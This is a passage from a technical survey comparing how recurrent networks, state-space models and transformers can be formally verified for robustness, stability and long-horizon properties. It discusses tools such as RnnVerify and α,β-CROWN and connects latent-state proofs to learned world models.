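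Tran and colleagues also offer an approximate version that avoids the cuts by enclosing each undecided ReLU in a triangle and keeping a single star. On a network with two recurrent layers of four memory units, at 20 steps, it proved 21 of 25 cases in 509 seconds on average. A faster setting, which estimates each unit's range instead of computing it, proved 12 cases in 0.43 seconds on average.

A fixed linear core never requires splitting the set of states into pieces. If its inputs come from outside the model, its states after $T$ steps form one zonotope, and if $m$ ReLU units read the state, there are at most $2^m$ pieces to check at that step, however large $T$ is. For 8 units and 20 steps, that is 256 pieces, compared with about $10^{48}$ under a bound of $2^{mT}$. The bound returns to $2^{mT}$ if a second core follows, because that core receives the ReLU outputs from every earlier step.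 The same happens with a single core in a rollout, where each output influences the next input, or when there are nonlinear layers before the core.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, in which some coefficients can only be −1 or 1. One hybrid zonotope can represent many pieces, which saves memory, but an exact query may still have to search through them.

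### Searching for an invariant

Jacoby and colleagues avoid both copies and cuts by bounding the memory as a function of time. Their tool, RnnVerify, works as follows:

1. For every memory unit, it proposes an upper and a lower bound that are multiples of the number of steps so far.
2. It asks an ordinary verifier, Marabou, whether the bounds still hold after one more step.
3. If they do, it removes the loop, lets the memory take any value within the bounds at any step up to a stated maximum, and asks Marabou whether the output can violate the property.
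4. If a check fails, it adjusts the bounds and tries again.

Marabou receives a network only one unit larger than the original, regardless of sequence length. On the small network where RNSVerify timed out after 24 hours, RnnVerify solved the 180-step query in 2.5 seconds.

The bounds can be loose because they must be proportional to the number of steps. For example, the robot's fading memory follows $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, with inputs between 0 and 1. The state can be 1 after one step, so the upper bound must have a slope of at least 1. After 100 steps the bound is therefore at least 100, although the true state never reaches 10. For this linear memory, the kernel sum gives the constant bound 10 without any search.

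On six networks of about 220 neurons, with 2 to 8 memory units per recurrent layer, RnnVerify proved 1,919 of 2,850 cases on sequences of 2 to 20 steps. The median time was 5.39 seconds and the longest was 95 minutes. It proved fewer cases on longer sequences, which Jacoby and colleagues attribute to the growing bounds. The inputs were unusually simple, since each was a random vector of 40 numbers repeated at every step before it was perturbed.

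Some of these verdicts are in dispute. RnnVerify declared the small network robust for all 25 inputs at every length from 2 to 20, but Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of them at 20 steps. They also report that the tool still declared the network robust when they allowed changes of up to 1, a hundred times the original limit. Jacoby and colleagues' query only compares the winning speaker with the runner-up, so a counterexample in which a third speaker wins would not contradict it. That may explain part of the disagreement, but it seems unlikely to explain the results with changes of 1. The two papers also disagree on the number of proofs, as Tran and colleagues credit RnnVerify with 2,191. The 180-step result concerns the same small network, so it is weak evidence that the method scales.

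### Proofs that hold for all time

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies a complete loop in which a recurrent network chooses actions and an environment responds. It expresses properties in temporal logic, for example that a pole always stays upright. To prove that a property always holds, the method looks for an invariant set that contains every starting state. One search starts from the initial states and adds newly reachable ones until nothing new appears. The other starts from all conceivable states and follows them forward until every remaining state satisfies the property. If either search succeeds, the proof covers runs of any length. As with SSMs, no procedure can decide every such property over unlimited time, so the searches sometimes end without an answer.

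The method requires the network and the environment to be piecewise linear. A mixed-integer program (an optimization problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables) can then describe several steps exactly, using a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU. These programs are slow to solve, so Hosseini and colleagues first compute interval bounds through time to determine the sign of as many ReLU inputs as possible.

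Their small example shows how much interval bounds can lose. Two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 feed the memory

$$z_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + z_{t-1}\big),$$

which starts at 0. Intervals treat the two inner ReLUs as independent, so the upper bound on $z_t$ rises by 1 per step. But the second inner ReLU is always at least as large as the first, so the memory never leaves 0. Boxes around linear cores are loose for the same reason.

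In the cart-pole task, a policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. Hosseini and colleagues proved that a policy with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole balanced indefinitely, and each query took between 5 and 12 seconds. The paper's formula limits the lean in only one direction, so as written it would permit a fall to the other side, though this is probably a slip. For a policy with one layer of 32 units, one query took 7,571 seconds and two others reached the 10,000-second limit. Both policies have 32 units in total, so the difficulty depends on what the network has learned as well as on its size.

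One experiment used a lunar lander model with two layers of 32 units and checked the lander's angle a fixed number of steps ahead. An unrolling tool needed more than two hours for 5 steps and timed out at 6. The new method took between 396 and 553 seconds for 10 steps, while interval bounds alone settled no queries beyond step 3.

Hosseini and colleagues say that their formulation also covers SSMs such as Mamba, but they tested only simple recurrent networks. A fixed core with ReLU layers fits their assumption exactly. In Mamba, the decay factor depends on the input and multiplies the state. When both are uncertain, their product is not piecewise linear. The standard remedy is to enclose the product between planes, with an error of at most a quarter of the two ranges' widths multiplied together. For a decay factor between 0.9 and 1 and a state between −1 and 1, the error is at most 0.05 per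 step, which could add up to almost 1 over 20 steps. The interval of Mamba's targets still bounds the state, but it doesn't show how the state relates to other quantities.

### Stability without a linear core

Much of what a stable spectrum guarantees can also be proved for a nonlinear network. For the update $h_t = \tanh(Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t)$, two copies given the same inputs converge if the norm of $W$ is below 1, because tanh never increases the distance between two numbers. The earlier tanh memory, with factor 1.5, violates this condition.

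*On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) gives inequalities on the weights that guarantee input-to-state stability for the gated recurrent unit (GRU), whose gates depend on both the input and the old state. An engineer can check these inequalities after training or enforce them during training. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) calls them conservative because they rely on worst-case norms, so a stable GRU may fail them.

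De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, study a network that needs no such test to keep its state bounded. One unit of this chaos-free network (CFN) follows

$$h_t = f_t\tanh(h_{t-1}) + g_t\,c_t,$$

where the gates $f_t$ and $g_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and $c_t$ is the tanh of a linear function of the input. The state therefore always stays between −2 and 2. But two copies with the same inputs may never converge, since the gates depend on the old state. The paper gives a condition on the weights that rules this out, and all the CFNs that De Carli and colleagues trained without a penalty violated it. This does not prove that they were unstable, because the condition is only sufficient.

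De Carli and colleagues then propose a decoupled-gate network (DGN), whose gates depend only on the input to the layer, as in Mamba. If two copies receive the same inputs, then

$$|h_t - h'_t| = f_t\,|\tanh h_{t-1} - \tanh h'_{t-1}| \le f_t\,|h_{t-1}-h'_{t-1}|.$$

The gate $f_t$ now limits the difference just as a decay factor does in a gated linear core. The last step is an inequality for the DGN, whereas for a linear core it would be an equality and give exact values. The inequality is still enough for a guarantee that covers every length and needs no constraint during training.

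The guarantee can be weak. With bounded inputs, the largest possible $f_t$ is below 1, but how far below depends on the weights. If they allow the gate's argument to reach 10, $f_t$ can be 0.99995, and the guarantee only limits memory to about 22,000 steps. Mamba has the same problem when the certified lower bound on the timescale is tiny.

Unlike the CFN, the DGN also cannot hold a fact forever. A CFN unit with $f_t = 0.5$, $c_t = 0.9$ and $g_t$ equal to the logistic function of $20h_{t-1}-8$ has two stable resting states, near 0 and 1.3, so it could remember that a button has permanently opened the robot's door. A DGN with a constant input has only one resting state, as does a stable fixed core.

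De Carli and colleagues measured accuracy on two standard control benchmarks, with 100% meaning a perfect prediction and 0% meaning no better than always predicting the average. For a chemical reactor, with one layer of 7 units, the DGN scored 95.6% and the CFN 96.1%, against 96.5% for an LSTM that earlier researchers trained with a stability penalty. For four connected water tanks, with three such layers, the DGN scored 92.6% on average and the CFN 94.0%. A stabilized GRU scored 97.0% on that system, though with different data. The loss of accuracy is small here, but the networks and tasks are too small to predict how much accuracy a world model would lose.

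### Attention and a finite context

A transformer has no recurrent state to bound. In each attention layer, each position has a query, and each position it can attend to has a key and a value. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant, gives a score. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

The average keeps the output between the smallest and largest value for any number of positions, just as Mamba's state stays between its targets. Interval arithmetic can give looser bounds. Suppose there are 100 positions, each score lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and each value lies between −1 and 1. A single weight can then be as large as 0.0267. A verifier that sets every weight to its maximum at once gets an upper bound of 2.67, although the output can never exceed 1.

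Attention also has a sensitivity bound that does not depend on length. Suppose that every score changes by at most $r$, every value changes by at most $\eta$, and the original values lie between $-M$ and $M$. The worst change in the weights raises the scores of one group of positions by $r$ and lowers all the others by $r$. If the group had a total weight of $1/(1+e^r)$, its weight rises to $e^r/(1+e^r)$, and no other starting weight gives a larger increase. The output therefore changes by at most

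$$\eta + 2M\tanh(r/2).$$

Humphries and Midgley obtained the same expression for the near-worst case of one Mamba coordinate, where $r$ is the change in the logarithm of the timescale. Both cases involve weighted averages whose weights change by a limited ratio.

This bound is loose because of the products in the scores and the number of layers. Suppose that queries and keys have 64 entries between −1 and 1, and the constant is 8. If every entry changes by a small $\delta$, a score can change by about $16\delta$. With $M=1$ and $\eta=\delta$, the output can change by up to about $17\delta$. The factors multiply across layers, as they do in a stack of SSM blocks, so twelve such layers with residual connections would have a combined bound of about $18^{12}\delta\approx 10^{15}\delta$, even if the rest of the network added nothing.

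A transformer that computes every prediction afresh from the last 128 inputs is simpler to verify in one respect, because a proof for all sequences of up to 128 inputs also covers every longer run. But a verifier must handle 8,256 attention scores per head in every layer if each of the 128 positions can read itself and all earlier ones, and about half a million for 1,000 positions. Such a transformer also loses all information about the robot's door once the last button press leaves the context.

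### What the verification competition includes

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs tools from different teams on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. The 2024 edition had eight teams, 12 regular benchmarks and eight additional ones (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150.

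On a benchmark of vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, the competition version of Marabou could declare a property proven although a counterexample existed. Marabou had passed the problem to a commercial optimizer, which sometimes wrongly reported that there was no counterexample. The team behind a competing tool, α,β-CROWN, discovered the error. Marabou's claimed proofs, like RnnVerify's, depend on the software that produces them being correct.

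The winning α,β-CROWN team says its tool supports recurrent networks, transformers and general nonlinear functions. The NNV team, whose tool includes Tran and colleagues' star-set method, also lists recurrent networks. Neither team mentions SSMs. An unrolled Mamba block consists of products and smooth functions, so α,β-CROWN could probably process short sequences, but we can't infer from this how tight its bounds would be.

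### From the model to the room

None of the verification studies above checked a learned world model. Hosseini and colleagues used environments with known equations, which they replaced with piecewise-linear approximations. If a learned model replaced the environment, its memory would become part of the state to verify. The lunar-lander policy in their experiments has roughly 3,400 parameters, whereas the *Drama* world model has 7 million.

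Whichever architecture a learned world model has, a proof about its latent state still has to be connected to a statement about the environment. Hosseini and colleagues can state their properties directly, because a number in the environment's state is the pole's angle by definition. In a learned model, the state is a list of numbers without fixed meanings. Suppose a verifier proves that coordinate 7 stays below 0.5 whenever coordinate 3 exceeds 2. To conclude that the model never predicts an open door with the robot in the zone, we need a decoder that turns these coordinates into the door's state and the robot's position, and the proof has to include it. If the decoder produces camera images, someone must also define which images show an open door. A trained classifier could do this, but the conclusion would then depend on the classifier being right. The encoder can also map the first image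 to the wrong latent state, so that the rollout starts from a state that doesn't match the room.

One way to narrow this gap is to state the property in terms of something the model predicts and the robot can measure, such as a door sensor's reading. Training the model to predict that reading directly avoids having to interpret an image.

The other gap is between the model's predictions and what happens in the real room. Hosseini and colleagues handle uncertainty, such as wind in the lunar lander, by letting the environment return a set of possible next states. A learned model could do the same if someone knew how large its errors can be. If the real next state is always within 0.01 of the prediction and each step of the rollout shrinks differences to at most 90% of their size, the real and predicted trajectories never differ by more than 0.1. If each step can instead enlarge differences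 by 5%, the bound reaches 2.1 after 50 steps. The bound depends on the behaviour of the whole rollout, so a DGN-like network could shrink differences at each step even where an SSM with a stable core does not.

Testing can only estimate the largest error. Suppose we want 95% confidence that a 1,000-step rollout has at least a 95% chance of containing no error. By the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, the chance of an error must be below about 0.00005 per step. Showing this takes about 58,000 independent tests without a failure. The tests must be drawn from situations like those the model will meet, but a planner may then choose actions that lead to other situations.

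### The architectures side by side

None of these studies compares a nonlinear recurrent network, an SSM and a transformer on the same task and property. A fair test would require training all three to similar accuracy and verifying each with the best available verifier. The existing results are for different properties, so the sizes in the table cannot be used to rank the architectures.

| Architecture | Source of nonlinearity | Guarantee at every length | Largest case checked in these studies | Main source of slack |
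|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear recurrent network | The state update and its gates | If a search finds an invariant, or by design as in the DGN | Two layers of 16 units for unlimited time, and two of 32 units for 10 steps (Hosseini and colleagues) | Boxes that ignore how units depend on each other |
| SSM with a fixed core | The layers around the core | State bounds from a formula if inputs are bounded, and convergence under the same outside inputs | Thapliyal's toxicity classifier, with 8 state coordinates and up to 64 words | Step-by-step boxes and the nonlinear layers |
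| SSM with a gated core | Input-dependent gates and the layers around the core | Bounded state if targets are bounded; forgetting only with a floor on the timescale | One Mamba block at any length, with a bound too large to use (Humphries and Midgley) | The output gate and projection |
| Transformer | Products of queries and keys, softmax, and the layers between | Covered by a proof for the full context, if the model uses only that context | Vision transformers with a fixed number of image patches (Brix and colleagues) | Products, softmax and depth |
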